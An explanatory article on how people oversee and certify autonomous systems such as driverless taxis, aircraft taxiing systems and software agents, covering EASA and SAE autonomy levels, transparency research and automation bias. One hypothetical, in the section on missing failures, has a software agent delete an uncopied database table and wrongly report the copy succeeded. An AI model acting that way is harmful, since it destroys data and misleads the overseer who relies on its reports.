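# How people oversee, direct and coordinate with autonomous AI systems, and why certification depends on it

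## Autonomy, human roles and certification

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that selects and carries out actions for some period without a person commanding or approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, some uncrewed aircraft and software agents (programs built on AI models that operate a computer on someone's behalf). Someone still sets each system's task, someone may watch it, others share the road or file system with it, and an investigator has to work out what happened after an accident. Human oversight is a person's ability to understand how a system operates, detect trouble and change or stop what it does.

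Oversight affects certification, which is a competent body's formal finding, based on evidence, that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems Within United States Naval Aviation* (Costello and Adams, 2023) notes that current certification standards rely on a human with overall responsibility for the aircraft. The paper records a two-day summit in June 2021, where specialists from the US armed forces, NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration, manufacturers and universities discussed how to certify an uncrewed aircraft that takes on fuel in mid-air unsupervised. If no person holds the responsible role, the applicant has to show in another way that the aircraft will cope.

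### Three systems and the people around them

A passenger in a driverless taxi sets the task by entering a destination, and needs to know where the car is going and how to make it stop. Fleet staff supervise many cars remotely, so they need alerts that identify which car is in trouble. When a car cannot resolve a situation, such as a parked fire engine blocking its lane, a remote assistant looks through its cameras and suggests a path. The assistant needs an accurate picture of the scene and of the decision to be made. In remote assistance, unlike remote driving, the car still controls its own steering and brakes. Bystanders such as pedestrians, cyclists and firefighters have no screen or training, so they have to judge what the car will do next from its movement, lights and sounds. An investigator needs recordings of what the sensors detected, what the software selected and what the remote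 staff did.

The aircraft example is an experimental Boeing system that moves an airliner around an airport on the ground. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes it in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. When ground control radios a clearance, the system reads it back, plans a route, for example from the gate to the runway, and steers the aircraft along it. A lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, detects obstacles, and the system stops, follows them or goes around them. The usual two pilots stay on board, but the one who would normally steer now monitors the system. That pilot needs to see the planned route and the system's progress along it, and needs controls to change the route, override the system or disconnect it. With both pilots present, the design needs no remote assistant. The ground controller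 sets part of the task and needs a correct readback, though Boeing for now treats controllers, maintenance staff and trainers as secondary users. Ground workers and the crews of nearby aircraft need the aircraft to move predictably. EASA also asks the applicant to record the system's behaviour and its interactions with the crew, so that investigators can use the data.

A software agent can work on a computer for hours. For example, a programmer might ask it to move a company's billing code to a new database, then go to a meeting while the agent reads files, runs commands and tests the result. The programmer needs the agent to stay within the request, and needs a way to correct the request halfway through. The supervisor, often the same person, needs to know about any step that is hard to undo before the agent takes it. An approval checkpoint is a point at which the agent must wait for consent.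 Sometimes a colleague answers the agent's questions, as the remote assistant does for the taxi, and needs enough context to answer sensibly. The bystanders are people whose files the agent edits or whose websites it visits. Many of them will not know that an agent is at work, so they need some sign of whose it is. An investigator needs logs that connect each command to the instruction behind it.

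People in different roles need different explanations of the same event. EASA sorts those who need explanations of aviation AI into four groups: developers, certifiers, operational staff such as pilots and controllers, and those who analyse events afterwards. Developers, certifiers and investigators want detail about the system's inner workings, while a pilot wants a short explanation in time to act on it.

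### Automation and autonomy

Costello and Adams take their definitions from an aircraft terminology standard by ASTM International. An automated function acts without human intervention but follows rules and plans that people wrote beforehand. The US Navy's uncrewed MQ-4C and MQ-8 fly preplanned routes while an operator supervises, and would continue the programmed mission if the operator did nothing. With an autonomous function, a human delegates authority to the system to determine a new course of action, based on sensor data about its surroundings, when no predefined plan exists. For example, a driverless taxi does this when it finds its own way around a blocked lane.

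The two authors add that automated functions are deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, while autonomous functions typically are not. This test is weaker than the one about plans, because many neural networks are also deterministic once training has ended, and EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that the developer has frozen by the time of approval. Engineers still lack a list of what the network will do for every possible input, so it is more useful to ask whether somebody worked out the course of action in advance.

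Autonomy in this sense is a property of a function under stated conditions. Boeing's system would steer the airliner to the runway, and then two pilots would fly it. A taxi that needs no driver in one mapped district may be unable to drive outside that district, or within it in snow. So the phrase "autonomous aircraft" leaves out most of what a certifier needs to know, including what task the system performs, where, in what weather and who is watching it.

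EASA uses two terms to describe how the division of work between a person and an AI system shifts. The *allocation scheme* is the fixed set of tasks that either could take on, and the *allocation pattern* is who has which task at a given moment. In EASA's example, a system that manages an aircraft's altitude might only monitor and manage speed during cruise, but might also control the flaps, ailerons, thrust and attitude during the initial climb.

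### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of sensing, choosing and acting. A person *in* the loop approves each action, like a programmer who clicks "yes" before every command an agent runs. A person *on* the loop watches and can intervene, like the pilot who monitors Boeing's taxiing system. A person *out* of the loop takes no part while the system runs.

The ASTM definitions that Costello and Adams use are stricter, in that a human is out of the loop only if they *cannot* intervene or give guidance. A programmer who leaves an agent running overnight is therefore still on the loop while she sleeps, because she has a stop button. The looser reading, which puts her out of the loop, better reflects how much protection she provides.

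People's positions also change during a single operation. The taxi's remote assistant may be absent for most of a ride and then spend half a minute answering a question that is holding up the car. Costello and Adams accept that people can monitor and override an autonomous function if its designers provide for it, but the working assumption at their summit was that no human was in or on the loop, which is the harder case to certify.

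A person's loop position does not show whether they can do the job. In a September paper for the directors of civil aviation in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) said that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because the role also has to be workable.

### EASA's levels, from 0 to 3B

EASA sorts AI-based systems in aviation by what they do and how much authority the end user keeps. Authority means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The scheme builds on a 2000 paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who divided automatable functions into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing among options and acting. Levels 1A to 3B below follow EASA's 2024 concept paper, and Level 0 follows its September 2026 paper.

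| Level | What the system does | End user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions | No end user interacts with it |
| 1A | Helps a person gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps a person choose among options | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically; the person directs and can cross-check every decision | Full |
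| 2B | Takes some decisions and acts on them while the person supervises | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts; a person can override selected decisions after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no end user involved | Not applicable |

At Level 1 in this table, the person decides. One of EASA's examples at 1B is software that picks a radio frequency out of a controller's speech and suggests it to the pilot, who checks it before anything changes. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions itself, but the person can override it at any time. If a 2A system decides to continue an automatic landing, the pilot can still abandon the approach. At 2B, the pilot and the system share the work more closely. During a descent, for example, the system might manage speed while the pilot controls attitude and trim without touching the throttles. By these definitions, Boeing's taxiing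 system belongs at Level 2, since the crew can override or disconnect it at any moment.

At Level 3 the system has full authority to make and implement decisions, either with a person monitoring remotely (3A) or with nobody monitoring (3B). The table still gives the user "limited" authority at 3A, which can be reconciled with the system's full authority if the system needs no approval to act but a person keeps an emergency power. EASA gives the example of an operator who oversees a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. At Level 2 the end user remains accountable for the operation, and EASA says accountability at Level 3 will need separate consideration.

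People have a role even at level 3B. In Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, EASA's Guillaume Soudain said of an earlier version of the scheme that "none of these cases will fully escape human oversight", because full oversight of the design phase is a prerequisite at every level.

An EASA level is static, unlike the allocation pattern. It reflects the most authority a system can exercise across the high-level tasks it shares with the user, even if it rarely does so. An applicant in doubt should assume the higher level. EASA also warns against dividing a system into small functions before classifying it. Pilots are not expected to supervise every low-level calculation, so counting those calculations would raise the level unnecessarily.

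Level 3 remains the least settled part. EASA's 2024 guidance stops at Level 2. In June 2026 EASA released a draft third issue that explores Level 3, open for comment until 12 August. Binding rules are further behind. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, as of September 2026 EASA had not yet responded to comments on its first proposed AI regulations, which cover systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. Anyone seeking approval for a Level 3 aircraft function therefore has draft guidance but no AI-specific rules.

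### The driving levels

Carmakers use a different scheme, developed by SAE International, an engineering standards body. It is based on who drives and who takes over when the automation cannot continue. Engineers call it a fallback when the system handles that moment itself, for example by stopping in a safe place, and a handover when a person takes control. The last column of the table is a rough comparison with no official standing.

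| SAE level | Who drives while the feature is on | Who takes over | Nearest EASA level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person, perhaps with warnings | Person | 1 or none |
| 1 | Person, with help on steering or speed | Person | 2A |
| 2 | System steers and controls speed; person supervises throughout | Person | 2A |
| 3 | System, under set conditions; person need not watch | Person, on request | 3A |
| 4 | System, under set conditions | System | 3A or 3B |
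| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | 3A or 3B |

The same level number can mean different things in the SAE and EASA schemes. SAE Level 3 requires someone in the car who is ready to drive, whereas EASA's Level 3 includes operations with no user at all. A driverless taxi is SAE Level 4 whether or not remote staff can stop it, but under EASA's scheme their ability to stop it would determine whether it was 3A or 3B. Neither scheme covers software agents, although the same questions about authority and fallback apply to them.

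### The vocabulary of certification

An applicant, usually the manufacturer, starts by stating the system's *intended function*, or what it is for. EASA's September 2026 paper suggests that authorities also ask what the system should not be used for. Boeing might state its system's intended function as moving the aircraft along the cleared route while avoiding obstacles.

The *operational design domain* is the declared set of conditions under which a system should work, such as certain airports in daylight on dry or wet pavement. EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain. It reserves "operational design domain" for the more detailed conditions of the machine-learning component, because those determine what data the engineers must collect. For example, tests on dry taxiways don't show how a system will perform in snow.

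How much work the applicant must do depends on how much harm a failure could cause. Aviation engineers usually assign software a development assurance level rather than a failure probability. The level determines how rigorous the design and testing must be. Civil certification allows no exceptions. Costello and Adams explain that an aircraft may lose its certificate if its software falls short of the assigned level, whereas in the US military the appropriate authority can accept the remaining risk. Under limits EASA set in 2024, it would initially accept no airborne machine learning component at the top two levels, A and B, which apply where failure could have the most serious consequences.

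In its AI roadmap of May 2023, EASA said that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements an authority writes for a design that existing rules do not fully cover. American carmakers, by contrast, certify their own vehicles against federal standards, so no outside body determines whether the vehicles comply before they are sold.

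A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. For the taxiing system, the main claim might be that the aircraft will not hit anything at the stated airports. Smaller claims would support it: the lidar detects vehicles early enough, the brakes act in time, and the pilot can take over. Each claim needs its own evidence.

For example, under one of EASA's objectives, the applicant should tell the user about unsafe operating conditions early enough for the user to correct the problem. EASA applies this objective to a landing aid, developed with the company Daedalean, that uses cameras and a neural network to locate the runway. The prototype display shows an enlarged view of the runway with the detected corners, so the pilot can check them by eye. The guidance switches off when an image differs too much from the training data or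 when the system's estimate of its own uncertainty is high.

The applicant still has to prove that this design works. One sensible test would feed the system images from outside its declared conditions, such as thick fog, then measure how often the guidance stays on when it should not and how long it takes to switch off. Another would put pilots in a simulator, remove the guidance close to the ground and record how many notice and abandon the landing in time. Good results on the first test would not make up for bad ones on the second.

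## Observability, predictability and directability

Whether a human role is workable, as EASA says it has to be, depends largely on three properties of the system. *Observability* is how well a person can tell the system's present state, goal and difficulties. *Predictability* is how well a person can tell what the system will do next. *Directability* is how far a person can change what the system is doing while it runs.

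The terms observability, predictability and directability come from research on teamwork between people and robots. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) defines them in both directions, so that each party to a shared task can observe, predict and direct the other. For example, a driverless taxi needs to detect that its remote assistant has not answered yet. Human oversight, though, depends most on the person's ability to observe, predict and direct the system.

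### One property without the others

A system can be observable without being predictable. Suppose a remote assistant's screen shows everything a taxi's sensors detect, along with its speed, battery level and software status, but not its plan. The assistant can't tell whether the taxi will pass a parked fire engine, wait behind it or turn around.

An operator who can see a system's plan may still not have time to assess it. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a hypothetical air traffic control system that recommends where to fit an unplanned arrival into the landing sequence. The controller can read each recommendation, but the recommendations keep changing because small differences in the input data produce different sequences. By the time the controller has worked out how one would affect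 the other aircraft, the system has replaced it.

An uncrewed aircraft can be predictable without being observable. If its radio link drops while it flies a preplanned route, an operator who knows the plan can estimate where it will be in ten minutes, but cannot tell whether an engine is overheating.

A programmer who can stop a software agent with one keystroke but has no log of its commands has directability without observability. She might halt the agent halfway through moving the billing records and leave the database in a worse state than if she had let it finish. A taxi passenger with an accurate map of the route but no stop button has observability and predictability without directability. He knows where the car is and where it will go, but he cannot intervene.

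Johnson and colleagues use "predictability" to cover both whether a machine does what people expected and whether people can work out its goal from what it does. Some other researchers separate the two. A taxi that edges left before passing an obstacle may surprise the driver behind, but the movement also gives that driver a clue about where the taxi is going.

### Coactive Design: from a task to a requirement

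Coactive Design is a procedure for turning vague terms like "teamwork" into requirements that engineers can build and test. It starts from *interdependence*, the ways people and machines rely on each other during a shared task. Some of this reliance is necessary because one party can't do the job alone. The rest is optional help that makes the work faster or more reliable, such as a warning about something the other party hasn't noticed.

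The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the task into parts and list what each part needs, such as sensing, knowledge, judgement or physical ability.
2. Rate each party's ability to do each part: reliably, with less than perfect reliability, only with help, or not at all.
3. Rate how the other party could help. Its help might be essential, improve reliability, save time or be impossible.
4. Choose which of these combinations to support, then work out who must see, foresee and change what.
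5. Write those needs down as requirements, build something that meets them and repeat the analysis, because a new feature can create new needs or get in the way of old ones.

Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot from Terrence Fong's 2001 doctoral thesis. The robot could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one. A person could often judge this, but only after seeing the obstacle, so the design needed observability. The person's answer had to change the robot's behaviour, which required directability. The person also had to be able to rely on the robot to ask before proceeding, which required predictability. Fong used a handheld device that showed a picture of the obstacle with a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot's software decided.

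A driverless taxi behind a parked fire engine presents a similar problem with higher stakes. The table below applies the procedure to this case. The times, distances and pass rates are illustrative, and a developer would have to justify its own figures from the hazards on the roads its taxis use.

| Part of the task | Who does it and who can help | What the person must see, foresee or change | Requirement to test |
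|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the blockage | Taxi, with less than perfect reliability; assistant can confirm | See the object and the taxi's classification of it; foresee when the taxi will ask for help | In at least 95 of 100 staged blockages, the taxi requests help within 10 seconds of stopping |
| Judge whether it is safe to pass | Assistant, using the taxi's cameras | See the fire engine, its crew, any hoses and oncoming traffic | Images are less than 1 second old, and assistants notice a firefighter beside the engine in at least 99 of 100 trials |
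| Choose a path | Taxi proposes; assistant can correct | Foresee the path and any stops along it; change the path | The screen shows the path before the taxi moves, the assistant can reject or redraw it, and the taxi asks again if the path changes after approval |
| Drive the path | Taxi only | See progress; foresee that the taxi will stop for people; cancel the manoeuvre | With half a second of network delay, a taxi moving at 10 km/h stops within 3 metres of travel after the assistant cancels |
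| Cope without an answer | Taxi; a second assistant can step in | Foresee what happens if nobody replies | After 30 seconds without a reply, the taxi remains stopped and the fleet system alerts a second assistant |
| Inform the passenger | Taxi; assistant can speak to the passenger | See why the taxi has stopped; ask for help or end the ride | Within 5 seconds the cabin screen gives the reason, and at least 9 of 10 first-time passengers find the help button unaided |

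The taxi drives the path itself because a remote person would react too late. Johnson and colleagues came to the same conclusion about a walking robot, because with half a second of network delay an operator could do little to help it balance. The rule for unanswered questions differs from Fong's because a wrong guess beside a fire engine could injure someone. A taxi that stops to wait may block the next emergency vehicle, so a developer might also require it to pull over where there is room.

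Larwood and colleagues find requirements that this kind of table misses by asking how each exchange between person and machine could fail. They ask whether the system gives the same output for the same input, how much the output changes after a small change in the input, whether the system reports its confidence, and whether its performance falls gradually near the edge of its operational design domain. The question about small changes is the reason for the clause on asking again. Without that clause, an assistant could approve one path and the taxi could drive another.

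### A competition test

Johnson and colleagues used their method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk over rough ground, connect a hose and drive a car. The contest limited network traffic to encourage autonomy, but their team accepted a penalty for heavier network use so that its operator could take part. The team came first of 26, with 52 of 60 possible points to the runner-up's 39.

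The hose task shows what each property added. The team first recorded a successful grasp and had the robot replay it. Neither the robot nor the operator could check the grip during the replay, so the grasp often failed. The team then let the operator step through the recording with a preview of each movement, which made the next action observable and predictable. But an operator who saw a mistake coming could only abort and record a new sequence. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

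During the contest, the team ran 50 of these recorded sequences across five attempts at the hose task, and the operator had to intervene in half of them. Eight sequences failed to achieve their purpose, but the team recovered each time by retrying or taking another approach.

The result is encouraging, but it is the team's own account of one system. Nobody tested the same robot and operator with a conventional design, so the team's walking software or its operator's skill may explain part of the lead. The operator also supervised only one robot. Taxi company staff who each support many cars might not be able to intervene in every second manoeuvre.

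Johnson and colleagues recommend that designers provide enough of the three properties for the forms of help that the design supports, rather than maximise them, because too much information can be as much of a problem as too little.

### Two larger sets of requirements

Coactive Design starts from a blank table, but a developer can also start by adapting a ready-made list. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, published such a list for systems ranging from uncrewed vehicles to software assistants. Its *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) sorts advice from a survey of the research literature into ten themes. Three are observability, predictability and directability, although the guide treats predictability as a forward-looking extension of observability. Others include directing a person's attention to what matters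 and helping people judge when to rely on the system.

Each theme contains general requirements, nearly all with a reference to the research behind them. Under observability, a system must report its goals, status, progress and difficulties. Under predictability, it must communicate which actions it can and cannot take towards a goal. Under directability, the operator must be able to override it and take partial or full manual control.

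Many of these requirements are too broad to test as they stand. For example, one requires the system to match the operator's expectations under all circumstances, which no finite set of trials could establish. McDermott and colleagues expect developers to tailor the list, and recommend interviewing at least three to five experienced people in each role for about 90 minutes each. Developers then sort the answers by theme and use them to write specific requirements. For an autonomous telescope, the general requirement that operators can redirect the system's tasks became a requirement that they can intervene if it starts to close the dome.

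The team also wrote evaluation questions based on the themes and tried them in July 2017 on Advanced IMPACT, a prototype for commanding several uncrewed vehicles at once. Reviewers liked a progress bar that showed what the software was working on, such as retrieving routes. They also found that some vehicle tasks started automatically with no reason shown, and that a vehicle with a failed sensor carried on until the operator noticed. Their written answers became shorter and less useful as the questionnaire went on, so the team now recommends an interview. The trial is evidence that the questions expose gaps in a finished prototype, but it did not test whether developers who follow the guide build better systems.

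The European list, published in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), is more recent and specific to aviation. It comes from HAIKU, a research project on AI assistants that ran from September 2022 to August 2025 with about €5.8 million of EU money, according to the European Commission's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*. The paper, written by a researcher at the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, first identifies the kinds of AI likely in cockpits and control towers. It then reviews about seven decades of human factors research and sets out requirements for the gaps that AI would open in existing standards.

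The result is 165 requirements in eight areas, although the counts in the paper's category list add to 167. The largest area, sense-making, covers shared awareness of the situation, trustworthy information, explanations and emergencies. Other areas include roles, communication, training and staffing. Fifty-one of the requirements overlap with EASA's guidance. The set is broader than a regulator's because it also covers matters such as staff wellbeing and whether users will accept the system.

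Between December 2023 and January 2025, HAIKU applied the requirements to three prototypes, usually in a day-long session with each design team. One prototype helps a single pilot recover from the shock of a sudden event by directing the pilot to the instruments that matter. Such shock can disrupt thinking for about 20 seconds. The session on this prototype raised 27 issues, including whether the AI's guidance could interfere with other alerts and how the display shows whether the AI support is on. The teams could not answer many of the questions on training and staffing because the designs were at too early a stage.

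The design teams found the sessions useful and changed their designs afterwards. This is a reasonable early test of whether engineers can use the list. But it relies on the opinions of teams inside the project, so it is still unknown whether pilots make fewer mistakes with the revised designs.

### Transparency and explanation

Researchers often use "transparency" to mean how much of a system's state, reasoning and expectations its interface makes available to the user. An explanation is narrower because it answers a particular question about a particular result, usually why it happened. For example, a screen that always shows the taxi's intended path makes the taxi more transparent, while a message that the taxi stopped because it classified the fire engine as parked is an explanation.

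An explanation can be easy to understand and still be wrong. Engineers sometimes use a separate method to explain a neural network's outputs, and its explanations may only approximate what the network did. The HAIKU paper expresses doubt that such explanations can ever be completely trustworthy during a flight, and suggests also giving pilots an overview of the aircraft's safety that the AI has not filtered.

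EASA uses *operational explainability* to mean giving pilots and other end users a usable account of how the system reached a result, in time to act on it. It uses *development and post-operational explainability* to mean giving developers, certifiers and investigators details of the system's inner workings.

Another HAIKU prototype suggests alternative airports when bad weather or a closure prevents a crew from landing as planned. The crew needs to know, for example, that an airport has a long enough runway and that the aircraft can reach it with fuel to spare. An engineer checking the same software might want to know which inputs most affected the ranking across thousands of simulated flights, and whether the training data included enough winter storms. That analysis could take days, which is too long for a crew that has to choose within minutes.

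*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 articles that mention oversight of automated systems in safety-critical industries. It concluded that transparency helps an operator understand a system, but oversight also requires the authority and ability to intervene and reverse a faulty decision. A better display can improve observability and predictability, but directability also requires working controls and permission to use them.

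### The three-level transparency model

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published the most influential model of what a transparent display should contain, the situation awareness-based agent transparency model. It builds on the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around them, understands what it means and projects what will happen next. Chen and colleagues asked what information a software agent would have to provide to support each of these.

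| Level | What the display provides | Taxi at the blocked lane |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals and actions | "Stopped behind a fire engine; trying to continue east" |
| 2 | The reasoning and constraints behind its plan | "Passing on the left: the right side is too narrow" |
| 3 | The projected outcome and its uncertainty | "Likely to clear the engine in 20 seconds; view of oncoming traffic partly blocked" |

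Level 1 mainly supports observability, and level 3 mainly supports predictability. Level 2 can support both, because someone who knows the reason for a plan can often tell what would change it. If the taxi chose the left because the right was too narrow, the assistant can expect it to reconsider when a parked car on the right moves away.

The levels describe content, so two displays at the same level can differ greatly in quality. A projected path drawn on a camera image and a table of coordinates both provide level 3 information, but only the drawing would be much use to an assistant with 20 seconds to decide. Larwood and colleagues list this as a separate failure, in which an operator may be able to understand a recommendation, but not in the time available.

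### Does more transparency help?

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016) reports one of the main tests of the model. Participants commanded a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and a software agent offered them two plans for each mission, marking one as preferred. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the preferred plan was wrong because it did not account for outside information such as the commander's intent.

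Participants made better decisions and trusted the agent more as the display became more transparent, and their workload and response times did not increase. The agent was wrong so often that participants could not do well just by agreeing with it, so they had to accept good plans and reject bad ones, as a supervisor does in practice.

Transparency can also come from training. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave people an imperfect decision aid for avoiding collisions between ships in a simplified simulation. In one experiment, instructions before the task explained which features of the situation the aid based its recommendations on. This made participants more likely to follow the aid, which improved their performance. Such instructions are easy to provide and take up no space on the screen. But following the aid more often only helps if its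 advice is usually better than the person's own judgement, and a convincing explanation of how an aid works could also encourage overtrust.

In experiments with automated advice about uncrewed vehicles, people made more accurate decisions when the display showed more of the automation's reasoning, but a label giving its confidence in each recommendation did not improve their accuracy. Other work has found that showing uncertainty can make people trust an agent less and find it less usable. Lower trust can be appropriate, since people should rely less on an agent that is unsure. Displays of uncertainty should therefore be judged by whether they lead people to reject more of the agent's wrong recommendations without also rejecting more of the right ones.

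Reviews of the wider research disagree about how much transparency helps. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviewed studies from safety-critical fields. It found promising effects on situation awareness and performance without added workload, both when people respond to an agent's proposals and when they monitor it.

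Rajabiyazdi, who wrote a 2023 University of Toronto thesis on automation transparency, had reservations about reviews that summarise studies in words. From her statistical meta-analysis of ten studies, she could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. The studies were few and "transparency" meant different things in different experiments, so the average may combine helpful displays with unhelpful ones. Still, a developer cannot cite the research as a whole as proof that a new display will help.

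Explanations have a similar record. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) combined studies in which people classified things with help from an AI system that explained its outputs. People did better with this support than without it, but the explanations were not the main reason. Most of the benefit could have come from the AI's advice alone, and the type of explanation made little difference.

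Haag's result affects how a developer should test the taxi's display. If assistants make better decisions when they see the taxi's proposed path and the reasons for it than when they see neither, the path alone may account for the improvement. The developer would also have to test the path without the reasons, and include trials in which the proposed path is wrong. Developers of software agents need to make the same comparison, because a programmer may gain little from reading a long record of an agent's reasoning if they could find the same mistake from a short list of changed files.

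## Vigilance and reliance: why people miss failures they are meant to catch

Even a well-designed display helps only if the operator looks at it, understands it and still knows how to take over. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation makes all three less likely. She wrote mainly about process industries, such as chemical plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

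### Bainbridge's argument

Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which can be an arbitrary collection of jobs with little support.
2. What remains is mostly monitoring the automation and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it fails.
3. Taking over requires practised skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner.
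4. It also requires an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get one.
5. Something has usually gone wrong when an operator has to take over, so the job then needs more skill than usual.
6. People cannot watch for rare events for long. Bainbridge cites research by Mackworth (1950) to argue that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

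Bainbridge concludes that automation gives operators a task they could do only if they were already in control. The most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because they give operators the least practice.

The argument applies better to some systems than others. Bainbridge accepts that operators get plenty of practice if alarms are frequent, and that automatic shutdown solves much of the problem where stopping is simple and cheap. Stopping is often possible for a driverless taxi but not for an airliner in flight.

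She also identified a problem that practice does not solve. Companies install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, then ask the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A programmer who reviews thousands of lines of an agent's code is in much the same position.

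### Four ways to miss a failure

The *out-of-the-loop problem* is the difficulty people have in detecting a failure and taking over after automation has been doing the work. It can affect even someone who is formally on the loop, with a good display and a stop button. At least four effects contribute to it. Suppose a programmer supervises an agent that is moving billing records, and the agent deletes a table it has not yet copied.

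| Effect | Definition | How the programmer misses the deletion or fails to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of vigilance | Attention declines while a person watches for rare events | The command appears on her screen, but she has stopped reading |
| Loss of situation awareness | The person no longer knows the system's state or what is likely to happen next | She reads the command but thinks the agent has already copied the table |
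| Automation bias | The person accepts what the system reports or recommends despite evidence against it | She sees that the record counts differ, but accepts the agent's report that the copy succeeded |
| Loss of skill | Ability declines through lack of practice | She realises what has happened but no longer remembers how to restore the table |

Vigilance can decline within minutes, because a person watching a quiet screen has little reason to keep looking. Giving that person an active part in the task may help. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control, partial automation and full automation of a targeting task. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot made the final decision to release the weapon. Participants responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than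 under full automation. The faster responses suggest better attention, but they do not show that participants would catch more failures.

Situation awareness depends on making decisions as well as watching. According to Bainbridge, operators keep in mind the results of their own predictions and decisions rather than raw readings, so someone who stops making decisions stops updating their picture of the system. The experimental evidence is mixed. Of 11 experiments that measured situation awareness at different degrees of automation, five found that it fell as automation increased, four found no effect and two found that it rose.

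Automation bias can affect even someone who is paying attention. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deferring to a system's outputs even when contradictory evidence is available. Accepting a reliable system's answer is usually the right choice, and it is quicker than checking. To measure the bias, researchers have to include wrong advice, as the experiment on uncrewed vehicles did. More transparent displays improved people's decisions in that experiment, which suggests better design can reduce the bias.

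Loss of skill probably takes much longer, which makes it harder to study. Bainbridge cites comparisons of experienced and inexperienced operators, which show that skill matters but not how quickly it fades. Laboratory experiments on automation failure provide little evidence on this either, because most recruit students, who have no professional skill to lose.

### Better routine performance, worse performance at failure

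The 11 experiments on situation awareness come from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call the meta-analysis's main result the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder (*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, 2020). A system has a higher *degree of automation* if it does more of the work at a given stage or also handles later stages, such as choosing and carrying out actions.

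The analysts ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and compared the ranking with how well people did. A correlation of +1 means a measure always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
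| Workload people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally helped while it worked and hurt when it failed. The workload result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The analysts used only the order of the results, so the correlations don't show the size of the effects, and a designer can't use −0.34 to predict how many more failures an operator will mishandle.

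The trade-off was sharper in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This supports leaving people some role in decisions, but only two of the six experiments tested people after a complete breakdown.

It is less clear whether the trade-off applies to professionals doing realistic work. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested expert operators in a full nuclear control room simulator, using a computerised procedure system with varying degrees of automation. More automation did not worsen the operators' response to faults, and one measure of situation awareness improved.

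Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The fault was in a plant valve, while the procedure system that helped the operators kept working. The study did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews per condition it might have missed a real difference. The awareness questions covered which readings were important, not their current values. The operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did follow the predicted pattern.

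The first objection is the strongest, because the help people get from a working system is little evidence of what happens when that system fails. But the objection does not show that the trade-off exists in real control rooms, and Wickens and colleagues accept that this is still an open question. In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether experiments on simple systems can predict performance on complex ones at all.

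NASA training slides describe the same trade-off and add that transparency can reduce the problems that arise when automation fails. The 2014 analysis found no benefit from better displays, but it included too few studies to rule one out.

### Calibrated trust

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone achieve their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is what the person does, so an operator may trust a system but not use it because switching it on takes too long.

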